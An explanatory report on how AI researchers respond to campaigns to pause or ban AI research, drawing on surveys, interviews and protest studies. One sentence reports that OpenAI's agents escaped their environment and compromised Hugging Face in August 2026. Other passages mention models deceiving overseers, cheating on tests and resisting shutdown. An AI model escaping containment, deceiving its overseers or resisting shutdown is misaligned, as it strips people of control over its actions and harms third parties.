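# How AI researchers respond to campaigns against AI research

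## Who is campaigning against AI research, and what could the campaigns do to researchers?

Since 2023, organised groups in several countries have asked companies and governments to pause, stop or ban some or all research on artificial intelligence. These halt campaigns address voters, legislators and company heads. They also reach practitioners, the researchers and engineers who study and build AI systems in universities and companies. It matters to a campaign whether practitioners come to support it or become more opposed, because they choose what to work on and for whom, and a government that wants to limit AI needs their advice on how to do it.

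No study has yet measured how campaigns to halt research affect researchers' opinions or careers. The evidence is indirect: surveys of AI researchers, experiments on protest and criticism in general, the history of other sciences that faced calls to stop, and the public behaviour of AI company staff.

### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research meant to make AI systems more capable, for instance at writing software or proving theorems. Safety work is research or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A safety researcher might test whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, or work on alignment, the problem of training a model to have the aims its makers intended.

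Making AI models safer takes much the same skills as making them more capable. An engineer who can run large training experiments on a language model can use them to raise its score on a coding test or to find out why it cheats on one. Some techniques also serve both purposes. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique then helped turn raw language models into products that millions of people wanted. Many practitioners could therefore move into safety work by changing teams, without retraining.

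The overlap also makes the label "safety" contentious. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the activists and their critics, describes a fear of "safetywashing", in which companies point to their safety teams while building more powerful models at full speed. People outside the safety teams also worry about AI. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, leads the research that makes its models stronger. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

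### What the campaigns ask for

The demands differ in how much work they would stop and what would let it resume. The strongest is a permanent ban. Stop AI, a protest group in California, wants a binding international one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI smarter than humans, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (February 2026). A national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026 used the slogan "Freeze", but its demand was milder than a permanent ban. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a notice for an organising meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for a pause until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits.

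On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. At a London march on 28 February 2026, the British branch of PauseAI called for a global pause on the most advanced research now under way, to last "until we know how to build powerful AI safely" (PauseAI, 2026).

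Some campaigners want a conditional pause, in which a company commits to stop frontier development if every other major developer does the same. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported that dozens of people demanded this outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026. The mildest demand is for preparation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, with slowing down as an option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees' text "doesn't call for a stop or a pause".

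On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The penalties run to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This threshold is much lower than the Future of Life Institute's, and a capabilities researcher could reasonably suspect that it already covers her current project.

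Stronger restrictions would generally hurt researchers more. Pacing tools would let everyone keep their job. A conditional ban would stop some capabilities work but make safety work more important, since only safety research could produce the scientific agreement needed to lift the ban. A permanent ban on AGI would also remove most of the purpose of research on making AGI safe.

### The campaigners

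The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is the oldest of the main groups. It has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe and works through open letters, polls and paid publicity. It organized the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

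The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* drew a much more unusual mix of signatories. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

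The institute released a poll of US adults alongside the statement, in which 64% agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, described the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which is a stretch, since the 95% must include people with no firm opinion. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, summarised the exchange in its newsletter.

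PauseAI, an international group that started in 2023, asks for a pause on the most dangerous AI systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. Its local chapters lobby officials and hold marches, and it forbids members to break the law. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimates that a London march PauseAI ran with a new British group called Pull the Plug drew about 300 people at its peak. A PauseAI protest there the summer before had drawn a few dozen.

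Stop AI, which formed in 2024, favours civil disobedience. Its members have sat down in front of OpenAI's entrances, and the group claimed in an October 2024 press release that a few people doing this repeatedly could easily stop AGI development. One of its organisers wrote more cautiously in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small blockade could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together. The group describes itself as non-violent, but in late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by an activist. Transformer wrote that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence in response.

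Stop the AI Race, the group behind the conditional pause, owes much to Michaël Trazzi, who had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. It marches to the companies' offices and invites their staff to join. Its narrow demand has attracted people who would have avoided a general protest. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) praised the demand's "elegance" and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march on the theme of "AI BAD". The group departed from that demand in September 2026, when Trazzi announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city, with no condition about what rivals do.

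ControlAI, a nonprofit in London, spends less time on street protests and more on lobbying legislators for binding limits on superintelligence. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles also backed by trade unions and religious organisations.

The newest campaign is the Freeze AI coalition. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable, the organisation behind it. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and wants binding federal law by 2030. Its partners for the October walkout came to include National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Of the AI groups described above, Irreplaceable listed only Stop the AI Race as a partner.

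The name comes from the nuclear freeze movement, which drew roughly a million people to Central Park in June 1982. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) recommends that movement as a model and credits part of its success to a simple demand that applied to both superpowers. The conditional pause is the closest modern equivalent of that demand. The Boston students who joined the walkout wanted a national freeze, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

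KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists rallied across 50 US cities and campuses on a single day, but only about two dozen stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, some with signs about data centres and water. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students walked out at Purchase College in New York. Because these crowds were small, most practitioners have probably encountered the campaigns on a screen or through colleagues, and seldom in person.

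### Five things a protest could do to one researcher

Ruth, an invented engineer, has spent four years at a frontier company making training runs cheaper, which is capabilities work. She has read about the risks and finds them plausible on some days, but has never mentioned this at the office. One morning two dozen people with placards stand near the entrance, and a speaker says her employer is gambling with everybody's lives.

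Ruth might move to safety work. The speaker mentions that nobody can reliably tell when a model is hiding something, she sees that her skills fit the problem, and by spring she has changed teams.

An AI researcher might support a slowdown without leaving her job. She might sign a letter, for example, and then go back to making the next training run cheaper. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) named a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill while still employed there.

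A researcher may instead leave the field because she concludes that no job at the company is defensible, or because she is tired of defending hers. If worried researchers leave, average concern among the remaining staff falls even though nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change in the make-up of a group caused by who joins or leaves it.

A campaign might lead a researcher to keep her doubts to herself without changing her opinion. If her colleagues joke about the protesters, she may decide that voicing any doubt would make them see her as one of the protesters. This kind of silence leaves almost no trace, though anonymous signatures hint at it. On the first day of the July 2026 staff statement, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The count doesn't show whether they feared their employers, their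 colleagues or an association with activists.

Finally, she might oppose the campaign. She hears an accusation against herself and her friends, and starts to collect replies, such as that China will not stop or that the models will help to cure diseases. If she and other targets of the campaign use those replies to organise against it, this is called countermobilisation. Such efforts already have funding. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that had more than $100 million at its launch in August 2025, supports candidates who favour the industry. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

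The five effects can happen one after another. Ruth could stay silent for a year and then resign, and an observer who saw only the resignation would date the campaign's effect a year too late.

### Why support and recruitment need separate counts

A signature from an AI company employee may show that safety is gaining ground, as campaigners and journalists tend to assume, but signing takes a minute and doesn't change the signer's daily work. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, 100 of whom work on safety. After a campaign, 300 sign a call for a slowdown, nobody changes teams, and 20 of the safety researchers resign in protest. The company has gone from no public supporters of a slowdown to 300, but it has lost a fifth of its safety researchers. Some of the 20 may continue safety work elsewhere, which a count at one company would miss. Safety work can also grow without support for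 a slowdown, since a researcher may join a safety team because she thinks a pause is impossible or unwise.

Many of the visible supporters already worked in AI safety. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes three AI company researchers below the rank of chief executive. One leads a team that stress-tests alignment at Anthropic, one is an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and the third had resigned from Anthropic. The OpenAI researcher who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill works in its Safety Systems group. Their support is useful information for legislators, but no halt campaign recruited these people from capabilities work in September 2026.

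### Two rival predictions

According to one prediction, campaigns cause a backlash, turning people who could have been persuaded against the cause. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He was thinking more about policy than careers, but the argument extends easily to Ruth. If worrying about AI becomes associated with protesters, she has a reason to stop worrying, or at least to stop saying that she worries.

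The competing prediction is that campaigns win people over by making concern respectable. The Future of Life Institute said its statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts oppose a rush to superintelligence. A belief is common knowledge when the people who share it also know that the others hold it. A researcher who learns that half her team shares her doubts risks less by speaking up. The Center for AI Safety similarly argued that critics used to dismiss talk of superintelligence for its lack of mainstream scientific and public support, and that this is harder when five Nobel laureates are on the list of signatories. But the list also includes a pop star and a talk-show host, and a sceptical engineer may remember those names instead.

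Both predictions can be true of different groups within one movement. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that confrontational activists can raise a topic so that "all boats rise", or can tarnish everyone, particularly if they turn violent. When a movement's radicals change support for its moderates, researchers call it the radical flank effect. Rogers's example of the good outcome is Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but, by her organisation's account, drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. However, that example is about the public and the government, not about workers whom a campaign asks to give up their jobs.

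The two predictions differ for people like Ruth, who are undecided and work on capabilities. If campaigns repel them, they should be less willing to discuss the risks or join a safety team after a protest, especially a disruptive one. If campaigns lend respectability to concerns about AI, they should be more willing, especially when the signatories are their peers. The events of 2026 make it hard to tell whether campaigns caused either change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that the industry's own leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary. This seems to support the respectability prediction, but the article attributed the momentum to unsettling leaps in the models' abilities that summer. In August, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,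 and OpenAI paused part of its frontier development. An engineer who changed her mind that month may have done so because of these events rather than the protests.

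## What do AI researchers think about the risks, and what has changed their minds?

Most AI researchers expect the technology to do at least as much good as harm. A halt campaign's support among them would depend on what it asks for. About seven in ten say that safety research deserves a higher priority, and between a third and a half want slower progress, depending on the question. Bans are much less popular. In one survey, two thirds of researchers opposed a government ban on AI that can feel.

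Most of these figures come from 2023 and 2024, before the leaps in AI's abilities in 2026, and most respondents work at universities. The figures probably reflect the views of Ruth's old classmates better than those of her colleagues at a frontier company.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, with 54% seeing more benefit and 33% a balance, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey.

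The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something equally irreversible, came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to how prominently extinction features in the media and policy.

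The 3% figure may leave out researchers who take existential risk seriously. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of ending civilisation might still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. The team also counted several related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 12%, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories. So perhaps one researcher in ten has a main worry close to that of PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute.

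A larger group perceives both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 41% as ambivalent in this sense and another 21% as positive. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and 4% positive. The ambivalent scientists are the natural audience for a halt campaign because they already accept that the risks are high. The campaign would have to persuade them that the risks justify giving up some of the benefits, at least for a while.

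### How likely they think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about extinction since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a version about humans losing control of AI, or one limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

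These numbers are poor forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that experts' predictions varied widely and shifted with small changes in question wording. The numbers are more useful as evidence that a large share of researchers do not dismiss the possibility.

The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month halt came out between AI Impacts' second survey, in the summer of 2022, and its third, in October 2023, so the two surveys also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The date by which researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who thought safety research deserved more priority barely changed, from 68% to 70%.

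That share had been 49% in 2016. The biggest shift towards safety in the whole series therefore came before the halt campaigns began.

The small changes after 2022 cannot be attributed to the 2023 letter. ChatGPT appeared in the same period, and AI Impacts widened its list from two venues to six, although researchers from the new and old venues gave similar answers. Still, support for safety research did not drop, as it should have if the letter had set off a strong backlash against that research as a whole.

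AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but the 2023 figures have remained the usual reference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the extinction question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

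In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 30% chose "somewhat slower", 5% "much slower", 27% the current speed, and 39% somewhat or much faster. On these figures, campaigners started with support from about a third of the field for a modest slowdown and very little support for a full stop.

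Later surveys seem to lean further towards caution. Tech Brew reported that in the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these, 42% chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7% chose "never". The other half wanted it soon or as fast as possible, including about two thirds of the 18 respondents from industry.

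The newest and highest figure comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Each team asked a different question of a different group, so the results, which range from 35% to over 50%, are not reliable evidence of a trend. Rejecting development "as quickly as possible", for example, is a much weaker position than favouring a slowdown or a stop. If opinion has moved, the alarming events of summer 2026 are at least as likely a cause as the campaigns.

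In the UCL survey, the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than the doubters to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). The data can't establish what causes these differences, but campaigners who convince an engineer that AGI is coming won't necessarily persuade her to slow down.

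Bans meet much more resistance. In May 2024, a team of philosophers and social scientists surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel from their own point of view. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Researchers were also more likely than the public to oppose a government ban, by 66% to 41%.

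Most researchers supported some restrictions on machines that can feel. 68% agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, and 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems. They split almost evenly, 41% to 40%, on whether to regulate immediately. A researcher might well oppose a ban on these machines but support one on machines that could escape human control. Dreksler and colleagues also showed each person only half of the statements on governance, so each figure is based on about 300 researchers at most. Even so, the gap between researchers and the public is wide enough that a campaign that chooses its demand by public polling may pick one that most researchers oppose.

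Researchers who are very worried show the same reluctance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including 7 at frontier companies and 4 who had left one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses them. Almost all preferred measures to make companies more transparent.

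The 20 out of 25 can't be taken as representative of the whole field, because the interviewers looked for people who had worked on or written about self-improving AI. They found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts made in a training programme for safety researchers. The interviews do show that a researcher can rate a danger as urgent and still doubt that a hard limit would help.

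### Who refuses to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire from AI Impacts and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the questionnaire but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that the world should have at least one survey on whether AI researchers take the risk seriously.

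Refusals like Dietterich's can distort a survey's result even if everybody who answers is honest. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 400 might be seriously worried about a catastrophe. If 20% of the worried researchers reply and 10% of the others do, the survey will get 80 worried answers and 60 unworried ones. The result will be 57% worried, although the true share is 40%. If the response rates are reversed, the result will be 25%. In both cases the overall response rate looks ordinary for this kind of research.

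| Survey | When | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 9,407 | 582 | 6% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | published January 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues (interviews) | August–September 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% |

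The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. The 4% in the table includes only the replies the team analysed, after it dropped a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

AI Impacts took more precautions than most. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had little reason to seek out the survey, and their median estimate of the extinction risk was still 5%.

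That check addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey, but it is less useful for people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and didn't take part because of his views. From a tiny poll, AI Impacts guesses that objections like his might explain 10% of non-responses, or about 1,700 people. If all of them would put the extinction risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the share of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more would fall from about 50% to about 46%, which wouldn't change the general picture.

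The larger uncertainty is about the thousands of researchers who never reply. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and that she suspected junior people were more likely to respond. If she is right, this difference may not matter much here, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

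Halt campaigns could make this problem worse. When AI Impacts invited people who had declined its 2024 survey to give a reason, only 12 did, and 2 of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. The consequences they mentioned included advocacy for slowing AI progress. Two people are too few to generalize from, but if researchers come to see surveys on AI risk as useful to campaigners, those most hostile to the campaigns may stop answering. A backlash would then look like growing support in the survey results.

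### Are unworried researchers unfamiliar with the arguments?

Many people in AI safety believe their colleagues would worry more if they knew the arguments better. Field tested this by asking his 111 experts how well they knew certain technical terms and then whether they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Even so, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

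People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more concerned about the risks. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how humans could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% believed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

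His data offer limited support for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs and were the most worried group, and they alone could account for part of the correlation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

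The survey also shows that researchers can share some of campaigners' concerns without joining them. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A campaigner who assumes these researchers have never considered the problem will probably annoy them.

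### What happens when someone makes the case

In early 2022, before the halt campaigns and ChatGPT, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at one of two leading conferences. Gates asked each of them to respond to the standard arguments about AI risk. One argument was that a very capable system might pursue the goal its designers wrote down rather than the one they meant. Another was that it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal if it were off. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates reported in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023) that the researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who disagreed often said that testing would catch such faults, or that nobody would design a system with such a goal.

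When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates had also asked some of them whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more or have a specific research question or an incentive.

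Those numbers are high for a single conversation. But they depend on what researchers told their interviewer about themselves, and there was no comparison group, so some might have changed their views anyway. Gates was also less likely to ask about alignment work when a researcher had already rejected the arguments, which inflates the share who were interested. The interviews were very unlike a protest, since each was private, polite and long enough for the researcher to object and get an answer, and no one asked the researchers to stop working.

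Short texts have had less effect. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages and measured their opinions before and after. Three were warnings: a sober summary by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't discuss extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and no passage clearly had more effect than the others. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

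On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The question resembled the one from AI Impacts, but added the assumption that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The median estimate of the risk rose from around 50% to around 70%.

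The less people had known about the arguments beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| How much they had read or heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The two people in the bottom row became less worried, which could easily be chance. The "experts" were people who felt expert in the arguments about extinction, and they didn't necessarily know how to train a model. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. They filled in the second survey directly after the event, so we don't know whether the change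 lasted. The speaker whose persuasiveness the study measured was also one of the two people who ran it.

The Harvard pattern fits Field's idea that newcomers' views can shift the most. If that holds for practitioners, a campaign would be most likely to persuade researchers who have never looked into the subject. There were still many of them in 2024, but there must be fewer by late 2026, after three years of letters, marches and news coverage. Most practitioners have now heard some version of the argument and formed a view of it.

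### How Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio is probably the best-known researcher to have moved from capabilities work to safety work. He described the change in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments about AI risk for years without acting on them, largely because human-level AI seemed far away. After ChatGPT came out, he began to see them as urgent because he concluded that human-level AI might be only years or a couple of decades away.

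Bengio also attributed the delay to how painful it is for a scientist to think that his life's work could do great harm. He wrote that people in this position tend to push the thought aside or take comfort in arguments against it. He has since said that worry for his children and grandson overcame this resistance.

Bengio says he changed his mind because of ChatGPT, not because of any campaign, and he signed the letter asking for a halt afterwards. That matches the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers' expectations moved by 13 years in the same period. But most researchers also saw ChatGPT and did not do what he did. Bengio was also unusually free to change course, because he was a professor with a secure post and a reputation that could survive an unpopular opinion. Ruth, whose salary and friendships depend on making training runs cheaper, would have much more to lose by reaching the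 same conclusion.

### Does talk of extinction put researchers off?

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that the AI safety movement drives away people it needs. Their review of published research, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a great deal of practical work on the faults of present systems, much of it unrelated to extinction. They argue that treating safety as a matter of preventing extinction may make researchers who care about safety for other reasons feel excluded. People who find the extinction scenarios implausible may come to resist safety measures in general.

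The surveys partly support this. In the UCL data, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI, about seven times as many as mentioned existential risk. Hype was the main worry for 5% of respondents, and for 10% of those who don't think AGI is inevitable. Van Erven's regret about the AI Impacts survey matches the reaction Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh predict. He called the talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems.

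Researchers seem able to disagree about extinction and still support safety work. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half of the respondents put the risk of extinction at 5% or less, but 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey defined that research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so the 70% may equally reflect the broad definition.

Another reply is that broadening the field could dilute it. Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger gains little if a thousand new "safety researchers" work on making chatbots more polite. A company could also count its ordinary product testing as safety work, which is the complaint behind the word "safetywashing". This objection has force if the aim is to solve alignment, but less if the aim is to win allies for a campaign, because an engineer who joins out of concern about surveillance or fraud can still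 sign a letter asking for slower development.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's claim about recruitment is plausible but will remain unproven until someone tests it. A fair test would describe the same research job to two random groups of engineers, to one as preventing extinction and to the other as making AI reliable, and compare the number of applications.

### Whom researchers believe

Researchers also care about who is making the argument. In 2023, 55% of those AI Impacts asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The UCL team's earlier report on its survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), similarly says that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, which means that they attribute public mistrust to a lack of knowledge. Respondents in companies were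 more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much.

According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the researchers thought it more important for society to discuss the risks of AI than the benefits. But they wanted the public involved "downstream", in decisions about how people use the technology, and not "upstream", where scientists decide what to study. Every campaign to halt AI research demands a say in those upstream decisions.

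Field cites a finding by Gates that machine-learning researchers prefer safety material by other machine-learning researchers, especially if it is technical and not too philosophical. A nurse or student protesting outside OpenAI's office is therefore at a disadvantage with this audience, even if she makes the same argument as Bengio.

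## Why might a researcher who values the field resist a campaign against it?

A researcher may reject a campaign because she thinks its argument is wrong, or because accepting the argument would be painful. Psychologists have mostly studied the second reason, which they call defensiveness. They have traced it to threats to a group people value, criticism from outsiders, pressure to give something up, and feeling morally judged. A protest outside an AI company can involve all four.

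Most participants in the experiments were students or members of the public, who read criticism of their country, university or hobby. None were experts judging their own field, so the experiments are better evidence of how defensiveness works than of how strong it would be among practitioners.

### When criticism of the field feels personal

Social identity theory divides a person's sense of self into personal identity, which sets her apart from other people, and social identity, which comes from the groups she belongs to. Ruth, the invented engineer, is proud to be an AI researcher. If a speaker says that AI research is reckless, Ruth's group loses standing, and so does she. Psychologists use the term "social identity threat" for the sense that a group one values is losing its worth in others' eyes. Ruth could escape the threat by leaving the group, but finding fault with the accusation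 is easier. The theory predicts that the people most attached to a group will look hardest for faults in accusations against it.

*Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2015) tested this on people who play video games. The parallel with AI research is fairly close, because the participants valued an activity that critics described as harmful to others. In the largest of three studies, 655 university students who played games read summaries of two other studies, one concluding that violent games make players more aggressive and one finding no such effect. The students could like or dislike each study, post comments for or against it, and rate its quality.

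The students were hard on both studies, with 301 posting only negative comments about the alarming one and 223 doing the same for the reassuring one. Students who identified more strongly as "gamers" tended to rate the alarming study worse (a correlation of 0.29), but ratings of the reassuring study hardly varied with gamer identity (−0.04). Gamer identity accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings of the alarming study, so it was one influence among many.

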